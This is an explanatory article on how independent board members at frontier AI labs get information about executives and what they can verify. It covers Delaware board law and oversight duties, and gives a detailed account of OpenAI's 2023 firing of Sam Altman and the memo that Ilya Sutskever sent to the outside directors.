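# Independent board members at frontier AI labs: how they get information about executives and what they can check

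## What independent directors do and how information reaches them

An independent director, also called an outside director, is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company or its managers. Shareholders and courts look to independent directors to oversee the executives and replace them if necessary. Executives work at the company all week while outside directors only visit, so the executives know far more about it. Economists call this gap information asymmetry. Directors get most of the information that narrows it from the executives themselves.

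This problem has been unusually public at the frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have both appointed independent directors and created committees that are supposed to be able to intervene. Outsiders struggle to tell whether these measures work. The law professor Ellen Aprill told him that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

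### The board, the managers and the meaning of independence

OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its statute sets the basic rules. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. In all but small companies, officers manage the business under the board's direction. According to the State of Delaware, the board's decisions include the business's long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executives. Section 141 also covers nonprofit corporations without shareholders, such as the one OpenAI's board governed in 2023, unless the charter provides otherwise.

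A board acts by majority vote, so one director with a suspicion cannot open an official inquiry or dismiss anyone alone. That director has to persuade colleagues, who often include the chief executive.

Delaware's statute defines independence for a particular decision. A "disinterested" director is not a party to the deal in question, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. A relationship of any kind, including family, money or work, is material if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity. *Overview of the DGCL’s Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records* (2025), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, summarizes the March 2025 amendments that made this status harder to challenge at listed companies. If the board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts presume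 that the director is disinterested, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. Nomination by someone with an interest in the deal does not by itself count against a director, so a founder can choose a director who is legally independent of the founder.

Judges have sometimes examined personal ties more closely. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Chief Justice Strine, 2019) concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. To sue the chief executive on the company's behalf, a shareholder had to show that at least eight directors, a majority of the board, could not fairly decide whether to bring the suit. The lower court found only seven such directors.

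The eighth was W.J. Rankin. According to the complaint, the chief executive's father hired Rankin as an administrative assistant in 1981 and made him chief financial officer five years later, and the family led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. The lower court had considered Rankin independent because he once voted against the chief executive on whether one person should hold both top jobs. The Supreme Court disagreed because suing someone is a much bigger step than voting against him. Strine noted that occasional dinners together do not compromise a director's independence, but earlier cases had found that co-owning an airplane or being close friends for fifty years did. On this reasoning, a director could be independent enough to set a chief executive's bonus but not to judge whether that chief executive lied.

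### Eight channels to the boardroom

Independent directors work part-time, usually with another career and no staff of their own at the company. Because they are independent, they also don't see the company's work day to day. The chief executive, alone or with the chair, normally sets the board's agenda, and people who report to the chief executive write the board papers. A director who wants to talk to an engineer will usually ask the chief executive's office to arrange it, and the engineer will know that the office was involved. Where the chief executive also chairs the board, as at Blue Bell from 2014, directors have no separate chair to ask instead.

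Directors get most of their information from board papers, the documents they read before a meeting. Management selects and edits these papers, which tend to leave out raw material such as individual test results, disagreements among staff, and options that management rejected. At Blue Bell, an outside laboratory reported presumptive listeria at the Oklahoma plant on January 20 and again on January 24, 2014. The board met on January 29, but the minutes for that meeting don't mention the tests, and neither do those for February or March. The board evidently met often enough to have heard about them. Minutes are only summaries, so the board may have discussed the tests without recording it, but the court had to interpret the omission in the shareholder's favor at that stage of the case.

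Executives control the chief executive's own report to the board more completely than any other channel, and it is the least likely to contain anything awkward about the chief executive. It can mislead without containing a false statement. In April 2014, Blue Bell's head of operations told the board of "a good report" from a state environmental regulator, and in September that an outside sanitation audit "went well". Both statements may have been accurate, but the company also had ten positive listeria tests that year, which the board never heard about, according to the complaint.

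Independent directors can also meet without the executives, in what is called an executive session. The big American stock exchanges require listed companies to hold these sessions, and the directors run them as they like. Directors can learn there that others share their private doubts, but the sessions are much less useful for finding out whether those doubts are justified, since nobody in the room works at the company.

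Committees can examine a subject more closely than the full board. A Delaware board can give a committee of directors nearly all of its own powers on a subject, and the committee can then set its own agenda, call in staff and hire advisers. Boards usually handle an accusation against an executive through a special committee, a small group of directors with power to investigate or decide a matter without the people concerned. A committee misses whatever lies outside its remit, and a board may have no committee for the subject that matters most. For example, the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, had no committee on food safety.

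At a listed company, outside auditors report to the board's audit committee, which gives them some distance from management. But they audit the accounts, so they can miss a safety or legal problem that has not yet cost the company money. Caremark, a health-care company, was under federal investigation for its payments to doctors when its outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, told the audit committee in February 1995 that it knew of no irregularities connected with the investigation. In June the board approved a settlement that included a guilty plea to mail fraud. Internal auditors, who are employees, can examine more than the accounts.

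Staff hotlines let employees report concerns outside the chain of command. Federal law requires the audit committee of a listed company to provide one for complaints about accounting, and California now requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for safety concerns. In practice, the legal or compliance department often sorts the complaints, and directors may see only a table of numbers and a few summaries that leave out detail. Complaints about the people who do the sorting are unlikely to reach directors, and anonymous complaints are hard to follow up.

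Sometimes a senior employee goes to a director in private, choosing which director to approach, when, and with which documents. This is probably the most likely way for a board to learn something damaging about its chief executive, and also the most one-sided. The employee may be brave, or may want the chief executive's job, or both. The accused person's version is deliberately left out, and the director may be unable to check the material with anyone without revealing who supplied it.

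The remaining source is the press, where reporters and their sources decide what comes out. Directors learn it at the same time as everyone else, usually without the names or documents behind it. Courts give news reports some weight. In April 2024 a Rhode Island pension fund relied on them to demand records from the media company Paramount, the law firm McCarter & English reports in *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands*. The fund was concerned that Paramount's controlling shareholder had diverted potential buyers to itself. Paramount replied that the fund had stated no proper purpose. In March 2026 a divided Delaware Supreme Court sided with the fund on access to the records. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) that "sufficiently reliable hearsay" could support such a demand. The ruling did not settle whether the fund's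 suspicion was true.

### The right to look: section 220(d)

A director who distrusts these channels can examine the company's books and "other corporate records" without a vote. Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code gives every director this right for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper.

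Shareholders have a much weaker right to inspect records, and the 2025 amendments weakened it further, as Perkins Coie's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025) explains. They can generally get minutes, papers that went to the board in connection with its actions, financial statements and a few other formal documents. For other specific records, they must usually show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the records are essential. Shareholders therefore see roughly what the board saw, without the access directors have to the underlying records.

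The law firm Morris James (2019) describes a director's access to company records as "virtually unfettered", and the case of John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, mostly supports that. While still a director, Schnatter wanted to know how his colleagues had come to cut ties with him after remarks that people took as racist, and he asked for 17 categories of documents. The two sides settled 13 of them before the ruling, according to the National Law Review, and on the remaining four the court allowed only communications about changing the company's relations with him. Those included relevant emails and text messages on the other directors' personal accounts and phones, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *New Chancery Guidance On Books And Records Law*. The court also rejected the company's argument that Schnatter's separate lawsuit against some of those directors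 made the request improper.

Executives often discuss the most sensitive matters with the company's lawyers, and legal privilege keeps these conversations from outsiders but generally not from directors. According to a Delaware Courts opinion, the state's law has since 1987 treated a company and its directors as joint clients, so the company cannot assert privilege against a director over material from that director's own term. In the litigation over the office-rental company WeWork, Chancellor Bouchard ruled that management could not on its own authority withhold the company's privileged information from a director. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Information Rights of Conflicted Directors* gives three exceptions: a prior agreement, a committee that properly excludes the director, and a conflict so open that the director can no longer expect to be a client of the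 board's lawyer. Under the last two, a director on the losing side of a boardroom fight may lose access just when it would be most useful.

The right has practical limits too. It covers records but does not oblige anyone to answer questions, and a director needs some idea of what to ask for. It is also slow to enforce. Papa John's formed its special committee in July 2018, and Chancellor Bouchard (2019) ruled in *Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc* in mid-January, six months later, whereas OpenAI's crisis lasted less than a week. The right also belongs to sitting directors. The law firm Katten reports a case in which the court refused it to an alleged former director who owned no shares.

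### Permission to believe: section 141(e)

Few directors investigate for themselves, and the law does not generally expect them to. Under Section 141(e), a director "shall be fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers relying on outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their competence. If a chief executive incorrectly tells the board that a model has passed its safety review, a director who honestly believed the report and relied on it when voting has a good defense.

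The rule is sensible because nobody can personally verify the workings of a large company in a few meetings a year. The law firm Skadden (2014) argues that people agree to serve as directors partly because they can responsibly rely on others. The protection depends on good faith, so it becomes less secure once a director has real grounds to think a report is false. A director who receives a credible private warning and does nothing about it is therefore in a worse legal position than one who was never warned.

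### The duty of oversight

Directors must make some effort to be informed. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" against its staff. Chancellor William Allen read that ruling narrowly in 1996, when he approved the settlement of a shareholder suit against Caremark's directors. He wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing it timely and accurate information. This is the duty of oversight, or Caremark duty. Allen also set a very high bar for liability, a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight, and considered the claims against Caremark's directors extremely weak.

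The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach it if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, not just carelessness. The bank in that case had paid $50 million over its employees' failures to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. Its directors still won because they had a compliance program and, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's (2019) summary of the ruling, no red flags had reached them. The employees' failure to report problems upward did not make the directors liable.

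Directors therefore face less legal danger when executives hide a problem from them than when they know about it. Strine's survey of earlier cases includes one from 2007 in which management had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee, and the court dismissed the claim against the directors.

Blue Bell's shareholder got further because the board had no committee, schedule or reporting rule for food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company with one product. The directors argued that regulators inspected the plants, that the company had safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that management regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine answered that management discusses operations at practically every board meeting of every company, so the duty would be "a chimera" if this were enough. The ruling only let the case go ahead. The court assumed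 the complaint's facts were true and did not find that any director had acted in bad faith. Another Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors in 2021.

Such claims usually fail. Courts dismissed one against General Motors directors after the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths, and another against Citigroup directors after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages. According to Strine, plaintiffs typically lose because they have to concede that the board had a relevant committee, a regular report or an outside monitor. Arguing that the system should have been better does not help. An AI lab whose board has a safety committee that meets and receives reports would therefore probably satisfy the duty, even if the reports were poor. The duty is also strongest where a company has broken the law, and much of what people fear from advanced AI models may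 not be illegal.

### Five steps of checking

The law therefore gives directors a right to inspect company information and a weak duty to ensure that there is information to inspect. It doesn't settle how much a board should check before acting on what it has heard, particularly about a named person. The scale below separates the stages of checking.

1. Hear the claim. At this point a director has somebody's word. If that person did not see or hear the event, the claim is second-hand evidence.
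2. Authenticate the document. Someone confirms that the email, screenshot or test report is genuine and complete, ideally by getting the original from the system that holds it. A genuine document can still mislead, because whoever supplied it also chose it.
3. Corroborate the claim with an independent witness. Corroboration means support from a source that does not depend on the first one. Two employees who heard the story from the same colleague do not corroborate each other.
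4. Hear the accused person's answer. The person needs enough detail to respond properly, and may produce the half of the correspondence that the accuser left out.
5. Test the claim against records that person does not control, such as bank statements, regulators' letters or an outside laboratory's results. Company files count for less if the people who keep them report to the accused.

A board can take the steps in a different order. Investigators often secure the records before they approach the accused, for obvious reasons.

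The scale also applies to good news. When Blue Bell's directors heard in September 2014 that the sanitation audit had gone well, they were at step one. Step two would have been reading the auditor's report, and step three asking someone at the plants. Step four would have been asking the head of operations about that year's positive listeria tests, if they had known of any. For step five, they could have used the laboratory results and inspection findings, which already existed. Any director could have demanded the company's copies under section 220(d), but according to the complaint, management had given the board no reason to ask.

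## OpenAI before November 2023: what directors were told and what they found out by chance

At the start of 2023, nine people sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Three of them ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; the investor Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded a rival lab; Will Hurd, a former congressman; and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's companies. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left by that summer, which left three executives and three outsiders with no one to break a tie between them.

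Most of what the public knows about this board comes from Toner and McCauley, who both voted to fire Altman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024, and both gave depositions in the case in 2025. They testified under oath, but they also had reason to defend their vote. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts from the depositions, published after the court unsealed them, and a jury watched parts on video in May 2026.

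Toner testified that OpenAI considered directors independent if they had no financial interest in it. Altman, the chief executive, held no equity, so he could present himself as an independent director, although a stock exchange would not have accepted a chief executive as one.

The outside directors seem to have had little regular contact with staff. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company". The directors did see a demonstration of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in summer 2022. But according to a note by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who helped test GPT-4 before its release, found that the board had not tried the model. Labenz also thought poorly of the testing, and in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from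 OpenAI?* he recalls about 30 testers, only half of them engaged.

The board had tried to add someone who could judge such things, but it considered four AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, and could not agree on any of them. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people from commercial startups instead. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, describes "a year-long power struggle" over board seats.

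### What the board knew about Shivon Zilis

Zilis joined the board in 2020. Her work for Musk was no secret, but the other directors did not know that he was the father of the twins she had in 2021. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that she had signed a confidentiality agreement. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022 because a news outlet was about to publish the story. The board discussed the matter and let her stay.

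The board seems to have relied on Zilis's own description of her relationship with Musk, which Brockman testified she had called "platonic". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026), reports that Altman called the decision to keep her on the board "a close call for me personally", because she had indicated that Musk was more involved than originally intended. He said he valued her advice and also wanted to stay on friendly terms with Musk. The chief executive therefore had his own reasons for keeping a director whose independence was in doubt.

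In a text message disclosed at the trial, which the board would presumably have wanted to see, Zilis asked Musk whether she should stay "close and friendly with OpenAI to keep info flowing". She sent it in 2018, after Musk left the board and two years before she joined it. Musk said yes, and that he planned to try to recruit some of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI alleges that while Zilis was a director she knew of his plans for a competing company before they were public. She resigned in 2023, telling a friend that there was "nothing to be done" once the father of her children was starting a competitor.

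Zilis testified that the relationship did not affect her conduct and that she did not discuss her board work with Musk. She had also voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which Musk heavily criticized. The 2018 message suggests that her colleagues were judging her independence without the most relevant facts, which she and Musk knew. It is not evidence that she later passed him board papers.

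Directors' independence came up again when Hurd left the board to run for president. According to Toner, Altman suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign while still expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. Because Altman had told them about the idea first, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could object that it was inappropriate, and he dropped it.

### The launch of ChatGPT

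OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

Two other directors support her account. McCauley listed the launch among the incidents that led to the firing. Zilis, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened without any communication to directors. It was the first concern about Altman that Zilis raised internally. All three women have reasons to be critical of Altman, but their accounts agree, and the company has responded about how much the launch mattered.

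Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Employees who knew about the launch reportedly bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A chief executive who expects a minor release might not think to tell the board.

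The board existed to make sure that OpenAI's public mission came before profit, and a short email would have been enough to tell directors about the ChatGPT launch. The launch is good evidence that directors received little news. It is only weak evidence that Altman deceived them, because nobody says he made a false statement about ChatGPT.

### Who owned the Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young companies, and OpenAI gave them engineering expertise and time. The fund held $175 million, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. The outside directors did not know that Altman owned the fund until D'Angelo went to a dinner where founders and investors asked him how it worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors.

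D'Angelo could not have given them a full answer. He emailed the board, including Altman, to ask about the structure of OpenAI's venture fund, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. They had first worried about fairness to OpenAI's investors, who might not share in the fund's profits. Now they were also concerned that Altman, who claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI, had not mentioned owning the fund. The board needed to know about his ownership because OpenAI's structure required most directors to have no financial interest in the company.

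Nobody now disputes that Altman owned the fund, but he testified in 2026 that he never received any money from it. He said he held the position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone with equity would have faced "adverse tax consequences". OpenAI had earlier explained that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to get started, and it took him off the fund in 2024. These explanations of his ownership are compatible and may well be true, but they don't account for why the directors had to hear about it from D'Angelo's dinner companions.

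The board had more information when OpenAI considered buying power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Both men disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis therefore knew who stood to gain from the proposal, but she still disliked it, calling it a "major bet on a speculative technology".

### GPT-4: three approvals and a test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed advanced models before release. Microsoft says the companies defined capability levels that would trigger a review, and that GPT-4 went through one. OpenAI's directors did not sit in on this work, so they depended on someone to tell them how it had gone.

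Hagey reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that Toner asked for the documentation and found that only one had been approved. In her 2024 interview, she had already said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", without saying which.

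This is a more serious charge than the one about ChatGPT, because it concerns a specific statement that turned out to be wrong. A director could also have checked it easily by asking for the paperwork showing whether a formal body had approved each enhancement. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the approvals was a factor in his removal. Her testimony shows what the directors believed, but not whether Altman knew at the time that the statement was wrong. He may have been misinformed or have misremembered.

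Hagey also reports that, at around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. McCauley confirmed this too as one of the incidents behind the firing. A director would have learned little about it from public statements. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The spokesperson did not mention GPT-4 or a skipped review.

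Asking for documents worked for the three enhancements because Toner had a claim to check. She had been given no claim about the India test, so she had nothing to ask for. Directors can catch false statements by checking what they are told, but they usually need luck or an informant to discover what was left out.

Altman has responded in general terms, testifying that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. Taylor responded for OpenAI in a statement to The TED AI Show, saying that a law firm's review had concluded that the board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security. That conclusion concerns the directors' motives and leaves open whether Altman's statement about the approvals was accurate.

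### Comparing accounts

In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a chatbot product, Poe, that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the directors had recently agreed that a conflict became too large when a director was closely involved with a company training its own frontier models, and Quora was not training any. When she objected, Brockman gave a different reason: D'Angelo was both a customer and a director, which was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

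Toner called Altman and urged him to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone removed D'Angelo from the board, and Altman agreed. She later learned that Altman had either not had the conversation or had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Brockman's complaint might have been sincere. But as a customer, D'Angelo could also talk to OpenAI's staff without going through the chief executive, and the board would have lost that channel if he had been removed.

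The dispute over Toner's seat followed in October 2023. She had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's, and Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that the paper enraged Altman. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, according to trial testimony that Field and Lopatto (2026) summarize in the live blog. When the directors compared accounts, McCauley denied saying this, and she denied it again in her deposition.

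Removing Toner from the six-member board would have given executives a three-to-two majority over outsiders. Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued at the time that Altman could have used this majority to appoint friendly directors and keep control for good, and inferred that this was his motive. The plan would have depended on Sutskever voting with Altman, though by then Sutskever had serious doubts about him.

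Talking to each other was the one check the directors could make without any access to the company. Toner needed OpenAI's records to verify a safety approval, and D'Angelo needed answers from its executives to understand the fund. McCauley, however, already knew what she had and had not said, and the directors could compare accounts without Altman knowing. An executive who gives directors different stories is relying on them not to talk to each other, and they probably won't if they are busy and meet mainly at board meetings.

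Comparing accounts helped directors check claims about themselves and stories that an executive told differently to different people, but it could not establish whether GPT-4 was safe. McCauley could say what she had told Altman, but the board had only Sutskever's word for what Altman had told him. If Sutskever had misheard Altman, or Altman had misunderstood McCauley, she would have denied the statement all the same. The obvious next step was to ask Altman about the discrepancy, but Toner acknowledged in her testimony that the board fired him without hearing his side or Brockman's.

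By then the directors no longer expected Altman's answers to help. In testimony that jurors watched in 2026, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She described resistance to oversight, lies, and "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behavior. She also said the board had heard from others about a culture of deceit among staff who copied him. Toner said Altman could explain away any single incident, and that the four directors who fired him stopped believing him only after years of such incidents.

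Altman rejects this. Asked about such testimony in court, he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Whether or not he meant to deceive the directors, these incidents gave them good reason to stop relying on him alone. People who have stopped trusting someone tend to read the next ambiguous event as another lie, but the incidents did not all depend on the same witness or the same kind of evidence. The ownership of the fund is undisputed, three directors agree about ChatGPT, and McCauley had first-hand knowledge of her own words. The directors began to get evidence from people who worked with Altman every day only in the autumn of 2023, when Sutskever and another senior executive came to them in private.

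## The 2023 memo: screenshots passed to three OpenAI directors

Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever told her he had serious concerns about Altman, as Robertson and colleagues report. The two had not talked often that year. The three outside directors did not work at OpenAI full-time, and had been forming their view of Altman from emails, a dinner and each other's recollections. Sutskever, who did work there full-time, could tell them how the other executives found working for Altman.

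His worry went beyond management. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that he told three directors he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and OpenAI's stated purpose was to build it safely. The directors could do little with an opinion, so they asked for evidence.

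### How the memo reached the directors

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said that he had several discussions with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo before one of them asked whether he had screenshots. He thought it was most likely D'Angelo, though all three may have asked together, and he could not remember when the request came or its exact words. He responded by writing a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

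Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever said he was "pretty careful" about what he included and wanted to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. He probably showed Murati the finished memo, though he did not remember for certain. He showed it to nobody else at the company before sending it.

By then Sutskever had already told the directors what he thought of Altman, and he believed they should fire him. He had been considering it for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until enough directors left that the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reports his trial testimony that he had gathered evidence for the board for about a year. In the deposition, he said he had been thinking about removing Altman for that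 long, but had collected the screenshots because the directors asked. Either way, he had reached his conclusion before he put the file together. That does not make the screenshots false, but a person who looks for unflattering messages about a chief executive, with another senior executive helping, will usually find some.

Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors. He left Altman out because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. The memo survived and became Exhibit 19 in the lawsuit. Still, disappearing email is a poor way to deliver evidence that directors may have to reread, check, and show to others.

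Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent that to the board too. At the deposition, his lawyer confirmed that various lawyers had copies, and Musk's lawyers complained that nobody had given them one. A magistrate judge later ordered Sutskever to hand it over, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says*. MLex describes the memo as written by Brockman, but Sutskever's testimony makes clear that Sutskever wrote it about Brockman.

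The second memo may explain why the reported lengths differ. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which describes about seventy pages of material. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* summarizes it as seventy pages of Slack messages meant to show why neither Altman nor Brockman should be running OpenAI. If the 52 pages cover Altman and the rest cover Brockman, the Brockman memo would be about 18 pages long. That is a guess, as nobody has published the memo's length. The New Yorker may also have counted attachments or a different version.

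### The GPT-4 Turbo claim, link by link

One section of the memo was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, or chief lawyer. Sutskever alleged that Altman had misreported the legal team's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, needed review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

The claim reached the directors in these steps:

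1. Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board.
2. Murati asked Kwon, and his answer did not match what Altman had told her.
3. Murati gave Sutskever screenshots.
4. Sutskever put the screenshots in the memo, with his own heading, and emailed it to the three directors.
5. The directors treated the episode as one of their reasons for firing Altman.

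Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge of any step before the third. He testified that he did not speak to Kwon about it. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether Kwon had been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, Sutskever answered, "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it." He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had been for or against sending it there, though at the time he had thought he knew.

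When McCauley testified, Musk's lawyer asked whether one of the incidents behind the firing was Altman's misrepresentation about the legal department and GPT-4 Turbo. She said yes, and added that "we saw screenshots to that effect", according to Heath. On the five-step scale of checking, screenshots forwarded by a colleague fall somewhere between the first and second steps. The directors had a document to look at, but it is unclear whether anyone compared it with the original messages on OpenAI's systems or read the messages before and after.

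Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that jurors watched Murati's sworn, recorded deposition in May 2026. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she said "No." She explained that she had spoken to Altman and then to Kwon, found "misalignment" between the two, and confirmed that their accounts "were not the same thing". To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the safety board.

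Murati's account is much better evidence than the directors had from Sutskever's memo alone, because she heard both Altman's statement and Kwon's answer herself. On her account, the two men told her different things, but she did not hear anything Kwon or his staff may have said to Altman. Altman might have invented the legal department's view, misunderstood a hurried conversation, talked to a different lawyer, or talked to Kwon before Kwon had thought it through. Kwon's testimony and his messages to Altman would be the most useful evidence for distinguishing these possibilities. In late 2023, he and everyone else in the chain worked at OpenAI.

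Wang reports that Altman told the court he "was not trying to deceive the board" and had not been aware of some of the specific accusations. This general denial does not settle what he told Murati about the lawyers.

Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo asked Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct. But if Murati's testimony is right, she sent the model for review, so the first half of the assumption is wrong. Her testimony supports the narrower charge that Altman made a false statement to a senior colleague, who caught it with one conversation.

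The earlier complaint was that Altman had misled the directors about three GPT-4 enhancements, and Toner could check what he said by asking for the paperwork. He allegedly misled Murati about GPT-4 Turbo in a statement that no board paper would have contained, so the directors could learn of it only if she or someone close to her decided to tell them.

### Y Combinator, Stripe and other stories

One claim in the memo had passed through more people, at least three, before the directors read it. Sutskever wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", such as creating chaos and setting people against each other. YC is Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran before he worked full-time at OpenAI. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it, and his testimony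 does not establish how Lightcap would have known. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has since publicly denied that it fired Altman.

Sutskever also wrote that, as he understood it, the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, who worked there before co-founding OpenAI. Murati was again his source. He did not ask Brockman about it, and when Eddy asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He also said, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." He did not cite the need to keep the memo secret.

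These two claims were probably the weakest in the file, and they may have influenced the directors more than they should have. A story that an executive's previous employer got rid of him for the same faults makes every later incident look like part of a habit. If the story is wrong, it distorts how the directors read the rest of the file.

Murati was also the source for a claim that Altman had set her against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. According to the memo, Daniela's brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought Altman should have rejected them outright, though he admitted he did not know exactly what they were. People can reasonably disagree about whether this complaint about indecision belongs in a memo about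 lying.

Sutskever did have first-hand knowledge of one episode. He alleged that Altman told him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he called lying. Sutskever had heard one version himself and could ask Jakub about the other. When Eddy began to press him on whether this was lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questioning was close to harassment.

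The file also included texts between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever at first could not remember how he got them, then said he thought they came from Murati. She was not part of that conversation, so a careful reader would have asked how she got the texts and whether they were complete.

### The people Sutskever did not ask

At several points in the memo, Sutskever suggested people the board might want to talk to, who could have confirmed or contradicted parts of it. Eddy went through the names with him.

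| Person | Connection to the memo | Sutskever's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Kwon | The lawyer whose opinion Altman allegedly misreported | Did not speak to him about it |
| Brad Lightcap | Murati's source for the Y Combinator story | Did not speak to him about it |
| Greg Brockman | Subject of the Stripe story | Did not ask him |
| Diane Yoon | Present at meetings between Murati and Altman | Did not speak to her about them |
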